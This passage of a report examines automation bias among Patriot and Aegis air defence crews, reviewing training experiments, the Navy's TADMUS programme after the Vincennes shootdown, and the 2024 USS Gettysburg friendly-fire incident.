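| Countering an attack on the battery itself | 3.00 | 3.50 | +0.50 | No |

The soldiers reported significant improvement in six areas, but not in countering wrong classifications. This difference should not be given much weight, because the average gain for wrong classifications narrowly missed significance and was larger than the gains in two of the six areas. The six results are also uncertain, because making 11 comparisons increases the chance of finding an effect that isn't real. The usual strict correction would require a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed) below 0.05 ÷ 11, or about 0.0045, and none of the six would meet it, since the lowest *p*-value in the study was 0.009.

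A bigger problem is that the soldiers gave both ratings after the training. They marked their "before" and "after" skill on the same line, so it was obvious which answer the researchers hoped for. Asking this way can be justified, because people who discover how hard a job is may realise that they used to overrate themselves, but it depends on people remembering their earlier skill accurately. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers were judging a product they had made.

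The soldiers' answers about their earlier training are another reason for caution. Fourteen of the 20 said that they had often or always trained to counter wrong classifications by analysing information. But when the researchers watched other Patriot units train, they rarely saw decisions of any kind. The brigade at Fort Bragg may have trained differently, or its soldiers may have understood the question more broadly than the researchers meant it, but nobody checked either explanation.

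Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the program improved anyone's decisions on the job. They argue more modestly that training in decision-making may not need a faithful copy of a classified system. The trial partly supports this. Still pictures and public data were enough to make soldiers weigh evidence, disagree and explain their reasoning, and a unit can give a soldier such a program on a disk. But the researchers had no more realistic version to compare it with, so they could not tell how much the missing realism weakened the training.

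How much realism a simulator needs probably depends on the skill being taught. Trainees can learn to rank threats without switches or a moving picture, but to learn to spot a mislabelled aircraft they need accurate speeds and heights, because those are the evidence against the label. Some of the soldiers asked for more up-to-date data on how threats move. Training for vigilance requires long hours in which nothing happens more than it requires a perfect console or current data, and a two-hour program can't provide those hours.

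The Army could easily run a better test. Half of a battalion's crews could use the program in the weeks before a SPEAR evaluation, while the other half spent the same hours on ordinary drills. The SPEAR team, without knowing which crews had used the program, could then give each crew one mislabelled aircraft and one real missile.

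## Training operators to question the machine

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's recommendations unchecked. Telling operators to check is not enough, because a crew that stops to check everything will sometimes let a missile through. Training has to teach crews which of the machine's labels to doubt and how to resolve that doubt in time.

### One false label in three

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system tracks 1,000 friendly flights and two real missiles in a day. It detects both missiles and mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. The crew sees three missile labels, of which one is false:

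false missile labels ÷ all missile labels = 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1/3

The system handles 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, but one in three of its missile labels is wrong. An operator deciding whether to fire needs to know how often missile labels are wrong, because one who has heard only the 99.9% figure will think the label is almost certainly right.

The crew should next look for evidence that the software has not already used. A missing reply to the electronic challenge is poor evidence if the software used it to label the aircraft a missile, as it did with the Tornado in 2003, because a friendly aircraft given that label probably did not reply either. The same label from a neighbouring battery adds little if both batteries run the same software.

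Speed may be more useful. Say that 95% of missiles fly faster than some threshold, but only 5% of mislabelled aircraft do. Before the check, the odds are 2 to 1 that the object is a missile. Afterwards they are:

- fast object: (2 × 0.95) to (1 × 0.05) = 38 to 1, or a 97% chance of a missile
- slow object: (2 × 0.05) to (1 × 0.95) ≈ 1 to 9.5, or about a 10% chance of a missile

Operators can choose a good check only if they know what information the software used to label an aircraft. If the software has already used speed, the aircraft it mislabels will tend to be fast, so checking speed will reveal less. The operator then needs a source outside the battery, such as the battalion's information on returning flights.

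How much doubt is reasonable also depends on the day's mix of aircraft and missiles. Crews can't calculate this during a battle, but a briefing could tell them roughly how much friendly traffic and how many missiles to expect.

### Knowing which mode the system is in

Doubting a label helps only if the operator knows what the system will do while they check it. In semi-automatic mode, the system won't fire without the operator's approval, but in automatic mode it can fire during the check, so the operator has to order a hold first.

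Hawley and colleagues describe the switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control to the computer. They also reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. Patriot's two modes roughly match neighbouring steps on that scale, but if the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and engages the target in automatic mode.

Mode awareness means knowing what the system is doing now and what it should do next. Some of the Patriot soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed did not consider it a problem because training covers it. Others thought a lapse could damage the system or cause friendly fire. An operator who turns off or ignores alerts may not understand the mode, and one who changes a setting may forget to return to the right mode.

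A mode indicator on the screen does not eliminate mode errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) cites a simulator study in which pilots looked at the mode indicator of their flight management system and still made them. Crews could say the mode aloud at the start of a shift and before anyone changes a launcher's status, which would give a second person the chance to object. This habit might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, if Hawley's account of it is right.

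### What Patriot soldiers worried about

The interviews were part of the 2019 study of 29 soldiers, which is the main public source on how Patriot crews see these problems. Drzymala and colleagues took eight problems from research on automation and checked the list with staff at the Air Defense School. Each soldier then sorted cards naming the eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, from 8 for the most harmful to 1 for the least. The average scores leave out three soldiers from other specialities.

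| Problem | What it means | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of the system | Not knowing how settings and actions affect it, or what its limits are | 6.9 |
| Failure to combine critical information | Losing situation awareness because important facts go unnoticed or unused | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role | Not seeing how the operator, the system and the tactical situation fit together | 5.1 |
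| Attentional tunnelling | Fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
| Insufficient mode awareness | Not knowing what the system is doing or will do next | 4.3 |
| Track identification | Trouble identifying an object when the information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | Accepting the system's recommendation without critical thought | 3.0 |
| Double-hatting | Managing settings and controlling fire at the same time | 2.8 |

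Automation bias may have ranked seventh because training had fixed the problem. Many soldiers gave this explanation. The trial of the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer gives it some support, since most of the soldiers put a suspicious missile track on hold.

Alternatively, crews may underestimate the danger. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that the warrant officers were more worried than the others because they understood the system better and so saw more ways to be misled by it. More experienced soldiers also linked automation bias to long shifts, when operators become less vigilant and rely more on the machine. Less experienced operators may not have noticed this.

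The ranking does not show which of the two readings is correct. Every soldier had to rank some problems near the bottom, so a low score does not mean a problem is harmless. The categories also overlap. Soldiers described automation bias as a result of poor system knowledge, and anyone who thinks so might reasonably rank poor knowledge first and automation bias much lower. Individual scores for automation bias ranged from 1 to 8, so at least one soldier considered it the worst problem.

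Both readings may be partly right. Highly experienced soldiers said that operators who were careful about firing could still rely too much on the system in other ways. For example, an operator who did not realise that a maintenance fault had made the system worse at identifying threats could think hard about whether to fire and still be using inaccurate information.

The soldiers' view of track identification is also a little worrying. Most did not consider it a problem as long as crews followed procedure, and some ranked it low because the process has so much redundancy that no soldier has to identify a track alone. But in the F/A-18 shootdown, two batteries and a battalion centre all made the same mistake.

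Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training:

- Develop standard measures of supervisory skills, to supplement measures of results.
- Teach operators why the system does something, including its limits, as well as how to operate it.
- Help operators form an early mental picture of how the system, the crew and the levels of command fit together.
- Use team discussions of scenarios, away from the console, to trace the "third and fourth order effects" of an action.
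- Teach crews how to share work and communicate before they start exercises, so that they need less trial and error.
- Specify which data and messages build situation awareness, and where they come from.
- Train soldiers in one another's supervisory roles before they deploy.

The second proposal deals most directly with automation bias and also fits what the soldiers wanted. When asked which one skill would help most, they gave 31 answers, including eight about knowledge of the system and seven about critical or adaptive thinking. Many had learned how the system works by studying it themselves during deployments, when they had time and access to the equipment. The proposals are sensible, but the study did not test any of them.

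### A warning and a real failure

Laboratory experiments show more clearly what reduces automation bias, although their participants were mostly students. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people that an automated aid could fail with letting them experience its failures. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life support system, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and then named the fault. The students could check the alarm or the diagnosis by calling up the raw readings.

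The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the rest, it raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

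The lesson did not transfer to a different kind of failure. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted that diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

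If Patriot crews learn in the same way, practice with mislabelled aircraft will not prepare them for an object the radar fails to report. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function. A Patriot programme could include false tracks, missed objects, wrong labels and faulty identification equipment. It would still not cover faults that nobody has discovered, and Hawley's team had already warned that rehearsed faults become routine.

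### How long the lesson lasts

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulator to test the effect of a single wrong diagnosis on 88 engineering students. Everyone again received a warning. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students in each of the four groups of 22 accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

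| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One early failure therefore cut the error rate by more than three-quarters. It is less clear whether the protection lasted. After five correct diagnoses, students without an early failure made six errors and those with one made none, but after 20 the counts were three and two. With so few errors, the change could be due to chance, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. Among the students who worked through all 20, those with an early failure still checked more of the necessary readings, 97.4% against 92.0%.

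Those students worked for about two hours, while a Patriot crew may have to remember the lesson through months of correct labels. None of these experiments tested people weeks later. The Army could test how well the lesson lasts cheaply, by giving crews an unannounced wrong label at each recertification.

Checking more readings does not always help operators catch an automated aid's mistakes. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports an experiment in which 18 of 42 students with an automated aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of the 18 had called up all the readings needed to show that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it did not.

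The researchers called this "looking-but-not-seeing". It also appeared in the 88-person experiment, where five students accepted the wrong diagnosis after checking everything, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. A Patriot evaluator who records only that an operator opened the page with the track's speed could miss the same failure. It would be better to ask the operator what the speed was and whether a missile could fly that slowly.

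These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The review found the bias in beginners and experts, and in both individuals and teams. The conflict is smaller if "prevent" means "eliminate", because experiencing a failure reduced errors in the experiments but did not eliminate them. The review is a good reason not to treat a trained crew as a complete safeguard, but the method is still worth using because it may prevent many of the errors.

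### Responsibility and effort

Telling operators that they will have to answer for mistakes may not make them check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots flying simulated flights in computerised cockpits, and found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. A later analysis found a difference between pilots who said they felt accountable and those who did not, but it cannot show that feeling accountable caused the difference, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

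This does not settle whether accountability ever helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But a Patriot operator already knows that a mistake could kill someone, so a reminder or the threat of a reprimand may add little, and fear of blame could make the operator hesitate to fire at a real missile.

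Making it easier to question the machine may work better. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people judged whether an AI had correctly extracted figures from companies' emissions reports. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Air defence is very different from reading emissions tables, but extra effort could plausibly have the same effect there. If questioning one of the system's labels takes three radio calls and a written report, tired operators will probably question fewer of them.

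Experiments with paid volunteers may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no bias in four. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and three other studies of that type found only weak evidence of bias. Many of the volunteers in the remaining studies had no stake in the result and earned more by working fast. Patriot operators have a far stronger reason to be careful, but that does not help if they cannot tell that a label is wrong.

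### Knowing how the machine fails

The Berlin experiments used general warnings that the aid might be wrong and should be checked. More specific warnings may work better. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Wickens and others which found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance what kinds of errors it makes and why. Hawley's group wanted Patriot operators to learn how reliable the system was, what caused its errors, and when those causes applied. For instance, an operator could learn to distrust an anti-radiation missile label on an object descending along a published return route.

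The same research suggested that automation with a reliability below 75% is worse than no automation. That threshold is hard to apply to air defence because reliability depends on what one counts. In the invented example, the system labels 1,001 of 1,002 objects correctly (99.9%), but only two of its three missile labels are right (67%). Crews need to know both figures, which the Army would first have to measure. Hawley and colleagues wanted extensive tests to find the conditions in which the software becomes unreliable.

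General knowledge of AI seems to affect reliance in a less straightforward way. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. The advice could be right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

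People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand AI. If that is right, a short introductory lesson could make operators trust the machine more.

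But changing an answer can be the right choice. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them would have been wise to follow a reliable adviser. The people with the most background might have resisted only bad advice, or rejected good advice as well.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for other differences.

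The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. This is encouraging because it suggests that future officers can use information about a system's reliability.

The comparison does not show that West Point's teaching caused the difference. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but the study did not randomly assign people to military training. The task also used still pictures of aircraft, and the cadets had no battle to manage.

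Explanations from the machine do not replace this knowledge. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. The teams were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A Patriot display that listed the reasons for a missile label could likewise make operators more likely to accept a wrong label, unless it also showed the evidence against it.

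### Practice in disagreeing

Practice could make operators better at the task and so less dependent on the machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about one percentage point less often for each extra correct answer they had given in the practice rounds. The difference is small, and people who did well in practice may have been better at the task or more confident from the start.

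The reliability of the machine people practise with also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, their term for inadequate monitoring of automation. This would be expected if the machine is always right during practice, because trainees then gain nothing by checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

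The Berlin experiments suggest that practice should include real failures and that trainees should find out when they have missed one. Bahner and colleagues combined the two, so their results cannot show how much the feedback contributed. But feedback seems essential when the system mislabels an aircraft, because a crew that shoots the aircraft down in a simulator may believe they have destroyed a missile until someone tells them otherwise.

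### The cost of too much distrust

A crew can catch more errors simply by distrusting everything. Suppose that, before training, the crew in the invented example holds fire on 20% of mislabelled aircraft and wrongly holds fire on 1% of real missiles. Training raises these figures to 80% and 11%. For every 1,000 friendly flights and two missiles, the average changes are:

friendly aircraft saved = 1 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.6

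extra missiles let through = 2 × (0.11 − 0.01) = 0.2

Against two missiles, the training is worthwhile if letting a missile through is less than three times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Against 20, the same habits let through two extra missiles and still save only 0.6 aircraft. A level of suspicion of the machine that suits a quiet day could therefore be disastrous in a heavy raid, especially if the missiles carry weapons of mass destruction.

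Good training would teach crews to tell a mislabelled aircraft from a missile, which would help them reject more wrong labels without rejecting many more correct ones. General warnings don't teach crews how to tell the difference, so any effect the warnings have may come from greater caution about every label.

In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, students' trust in a diagnostic aid fell sharply after one early wrong diagnosis and recovered slowly. Even after 15 correct diagnoses, they still trusted it less than students who had seen no failure. Yet they did not take significantly longer to check its diagnoses.

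Checking can still take attention from other work. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students who had experienced missed alarms called up about 19 readings a minute when nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14 for the others. That much checking may be manageable in a simulator with two simple side tasks, but not for a crew facing several missiles. Ignoring a good machine can also make people less accurate. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, students with a working aid diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one.

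Kahn and colleagues' study seems to show far more distrust than trust, but its figures probably overstate the distrust. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. The design should have given the cadets about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it appears to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

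To avoid the same confusion, an evaluator of Patriot crews would need to record what the crew believed before it saw the label or heard the advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that any test of catching AI errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. A test for Patriot crews would therefore mix mislabelled aircraft with real missiles and score the crew on both.

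Testing each crew on one correct and one false missile label is enough to compare large groups of crews, but not to certify a single crew. A crew that decided by tossing a coin would get both right one time in four. With five of each, it would get all ten right only one time in 1,024. But if half the missile labels in a short exercise were false, crews would soon learn to expect errors, so evaluators would have to spread the false labels over many battles. The evaluations before deployment include enough battles for this.

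## How the US Navy retrained Aegis teams after 1988

The US Navy had to rethink its air defence training 15 years before the Army did. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy then spent about ten years studying how crews make decisions under pressure and how to train them to make better ones.

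### The errors aboard USS Vincennes

The Vincennes carried the Navy's Aegis system and was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, which the crew believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But one operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly because the equipment was still set to receive signals from the airport and had picked up a military aircraft there. Others called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Analysts later suggested that the computers had given the airliner a new track number, and that somebody had looked up the old one, which by then belonged to another aircraft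 that was descending.

The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed aboard the Vincennes and that stress had probably distorted how the crew read its data. In the Tornado shootdown of 2003, by contrast, the software's label was wrong. The Vincennes crew could have seen that the airliner was climbing by reading its height twice, a few seconds apart. The display made this harder than it should have been because it showed only the current height, not whether it was rising or falling.

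An earlier disaster also shaped the research. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris give both incidents as the reason for the Navy's programme. Unlike the Army's reformers after 2003, the Navy's researchers had examples of both firing wrongly and failing to fire, so they could not simply teach crews to be more cautious.

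### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Office of Naval Research sponsored the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which ran through most of the 1990s. One group of researchers designed displays to help a ship's captain and tactical action officer (who directs the fight on the captain's behalf) weigh the evidence about a track. Another worked on training.

The training group built simulated air battles around planned events that each required a particular response, an approach Hawley and Mares later recommended for Patriot. The group also exposed trainees to stress gradually. It defined stress as heavy workload, time pressure and ambiguity, as well as physical danger. Trainees learned how stress affected them, practised ways to relax and refocus, and then used these techniques in increasingly difficult simulated battles.

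McCarthy and colleagues describe one lesson set in the combat information center, the room where a ship's crew directs combat. A supervisor finds that the ship has lost its data link with other units and that nobody has reported it. In the first version, the supervisor shouts at the team, which becomes upset and waits for direction. In the second, the supervisor relaxes, asks what has happened, learns that the link's frequency has changed and restores the connection. Later, the supervisor holds a debrief to find out why the team did not change the frequency on time.

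Debriefs were central to the programme. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes a method called guided team self-correction. Observers record good and bad examples of four kinds of teamwork: exchanging information, communicating clearly, supporting one another, and showing initiative or leadership. An instructor then helps the team find its own mistakes and agree what to change. After a second simulated battle, the student acting as captain leads the discussion from a blank form, with little help. Leading the discussion also trains leaders to invite criticism, which a captain may find harder than giving orders.

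Teams could replay a battle on the new displays and pause it at a difficult moment. One such moment arose because the rules of engagement required a crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Persian Gulf, a hostile aircraft might be close enough to fire before it left that airspace. Inexperienced students often handled this situation badly, and pausing the replay let them plan what to do next time.

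### What the experiments measured

McCarthy and colleagues report that training in stress management, team leadership and critical thinking improved performance in separate experiments, but their summary does not include the size of the gains. Researchers compared guided self-correction with the Navy's usual debrief, in which the instructor went through events in order and did most of the talking. In an experiment with 25 Navy command and control teams, those that used self-correction developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In another, with 13 teams, those that used it worked together better and got better results.

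The last TADMUS experiment was the most ambitious, because it combined the training with the new displays. Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight teams of six that had both with eight that had neither. The participants were experienced officers at the Surface Warfare Officers School who were preparing to head departments on ships, and all had spent at least 48 hours on the simulator. Each team would fight four 30-minute battles set in the Persian Gulf while raters scored its decisions and teamwork.

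The full set of TADMUS courses would have taken about 12.5 hours, which was more than the experiment could fit in. The researchers cut it to 5.5 hours:

- 2.5 hours of computer lessons on making decisions
- half an hour on recognising good and bad teamwork
- 2.5 hours of simulated battles and debriefs

Johnston and colleagues wrote their paper in 1999, when four teams had finished, so it describes the design but not the results. The design could show whether the whole package helped, but not how much of any gain came from training. Five other teams had tried the displays without the training, but no team was to have the training without the displays. With eight teams in each group, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, of about 1.5 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers had also struggled to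 get raters to agree on how well a team had made its decisions, and had to redesign the scoring and retrain the raters.

The bigger gap is that the teams would take their tests on the same day as their team training. Even an excellent result would not show that they could do as well six months later, at the end of a long night in the Red Sea.

### From the laboratory to the fleet

The Navy drew three main conclusions, which Hawley and Mares later presented to the Army. The first was that good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, which in turn depends on technical and tactical expertise that better equipment cannot replace. The second was that Aegis operators need training in adapting to situations their drills do not cover. The third was that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals.

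Some of the methods moved from the laboratory into use, and the Navy refined the self-correction debrief in a further programme for instructors aboard ships. By 1998, McCarthy and colleagues were also turning the lessons on stress, teamwork and decisions into a self-paced computer course for schools and ships. Budgets and crews were shrinking while deployments increased, so the Navy wanted training that took less time and fewer instructors. Because the research had found that a good instructor was crucial to learning teamwork, the designers used the computer to teach facts and basic procedures and kept the instructors for team exercises. This division is sensible as long as busy ships still hold the exercises.

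The Navy now certifies Aegis ships in stages. In the basic phase, the crew shows that it can on its own carry out each kind of mission, including air defence. After more advanced tactical training, the ship trains with the carrier, aircraft and other ships of its strike group. A large exercise at sea tests the group before the fleet commander certifies it for deployment. The Army's gunnery tables have no equivalent of this last stage, in which a crew works with the friendly pilots it must avoid shooting down.

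The Navy does not appear to publish pass marks or score sheets for these tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are harder than the Army's. In Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), a senior Navy official gave a general assurance that fleet commanders certify only units "manned, trained and equipped" for their mission. The official also acknowledged that 18,000 posts at sea were empty.

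### Is the Navy more cautious about automation?

Writers who compare Aegis with Patriot, including Scharre, often describe the Navy as more cautious than the Army. Aegis crews enter rules, called doctrine, that set what the system may do with each kind of track and when it must wait for a person. The captain is responsible for these rules, and the crew reserves fully automatic fire for extreme cases. The Patriot force of 2003, by contrast, had taught its operators to trust the system.

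The claim fairly describes who decides to fire, but nobody has measured how much protection this gives. A senior officer can still make a bad decision, as happened on the Vincennes. Her captain had authority over the shot and several minutes to consider it, but the people around him were giving him wrong information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also made the decision itself.

Some of the Patriot soldiers in Drzymala and colleagues' study had noticed that being cautious about letting a machine fire is also different from being cautious about the information it provides. In 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, trusted its equipment too much.

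### The Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group in the Red Sea. The group had just made its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with cruise missiles and drones sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. After the ships had defended themselves for several hours, the crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at both.

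The two aviators in the first aircraft ejected just before the missile hit it. The second crew accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) reconstructs the timing from the Navy's report. The crew first fired about a minute after detecting the two tracks, and again about 40 seconds later. The first aircraft was flying at 300 knots, had descended to about 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Anti-ship cruise missiles typically fly much faster and lower. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to the investigators, the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

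As on the Vincennes, the crew had information that contradicted its belief, but this time some of the equipment was also failing. The ship's electronic identification (IFF) system was malfunctioning, and the Link 16 data network had been unreliable. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information center was changing over. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown".

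### What the Navy's investigators found

The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means speaking up, and if necessary stepping in, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

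The lack of joint training is the best-documented problem. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had planned ten days of group training at sea before the deployment, but a shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast cut this to two. In Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a strike group official complains that "we never really got a chance to learn from the integration". The group had no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

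This lack of practice together mattered more because the cruiser's crew had no part in planning that night's strikes. Shukla writes that they had only a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which ships and aircraft would hand over responsibility for a target. Much of the watch team did not know when the aircraft were due to leave and return. Poor coordination of return routes had also contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003.

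According to Shukla, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. The crew reset the system five times in the last five hours without reporting the failures to the strike group, although its standing orders required working IFF. A Navy officer told TWZ that the underlying software fault affected ships across the fleet.

A crew cannot repair a software fault, but it can make sure everybody knows about it. The people on watch during the shootdown did not know that the IFF was not working, so they had no reason to treat a missing reply as weak evidence. Investigators found an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Although the Navy was cautious about automatic fire, this crew was not cautious about what its screens showed. AP reports that the investigation largely faulted the watch team for being poorly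 trained and relying too much on technology.

There is less evidence on fatigue. Business Insider reports only that it may have played a role, and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* mentions "physiological and psychological factors" that may have made it harder for the watch team to understand what was happening. Fatigue would be unsurprising after hours of combat at night, but the published findings do not show how long each person had been awake or whether a rested team would have done better.

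Investigators were much firmer about backup, concluding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". The strike group uses "command by negation", meaning subordinates act unless a superior stops them. The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group, took almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement to order a halt. That was too slow to stop a second missile launched within a minute of the first. Investigators also held that the strike group's admiral should have prevented the second shot.

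The crew had been certified, so it had apparently met the standard for a skill that it then failed to use. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, told Task & Purpose that the ship's watch team was "not adequately trained or proficient". The Navy therefore has the same gap between certified and qualified crews that Hawley and Mares described in the Patriot force, despite a decade of research meant to close it.

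### How long a reform lasts

The Gettysburg fired 36 years after the Vincennes, and its crew fell short in skills that TADMUS had tried to teach. One was forceful backup, which is close to what the TADMUS researchers scored as "supporting behaviour". Their 1998 lesson about an unreported data link fault applies almost as well to the Gettysburg's IFF.

A single shootdown is weak evidence that the Navy as a whole forgot the lessons of 1988, and the published findings do not include which teamwork courses this crew took. The Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and late 2024, and more than 30 US warships took part in the fighting over two years. Judging the training fairly would require knowing how often crews faced an uncertain track and correctly held fire, but the Navy has not published that figure.

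Backing up a colleague was still part of the Navy's training and certification in 2024, but a shortage of refuelling ships had deprived the strike group of eight of the ten days in which it could have rehearsed that skill across units. Practice could lapse in this way without anyone rejecting the lessons of 1988. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander for Europe and Africa, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency.

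The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The corrections should remove some of the faults that misled the crew. Software corrections stay in place once a ship has them, but the Navy will need to repeat the training with every new crew.

### Ships and batteries

An Aegis cruiser defending a whole battle group has 11 air defence positions, not counting the captain, according to *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003). A Patriot battery's control station has three.

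More people should mean more chances to catch a mistake. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each person has a 10% chance of noticing a wrong identification and saying so. If they act independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is:

three people: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

eleven people: 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69%

If half of those who notice keep quiet, the figure for eleven people falls to about 43%. It falls further if everyone shares a false belief, as the Gettysburg's team did when it thought all the aircraft had landed. A large team also has more people who need to hear about a fault.

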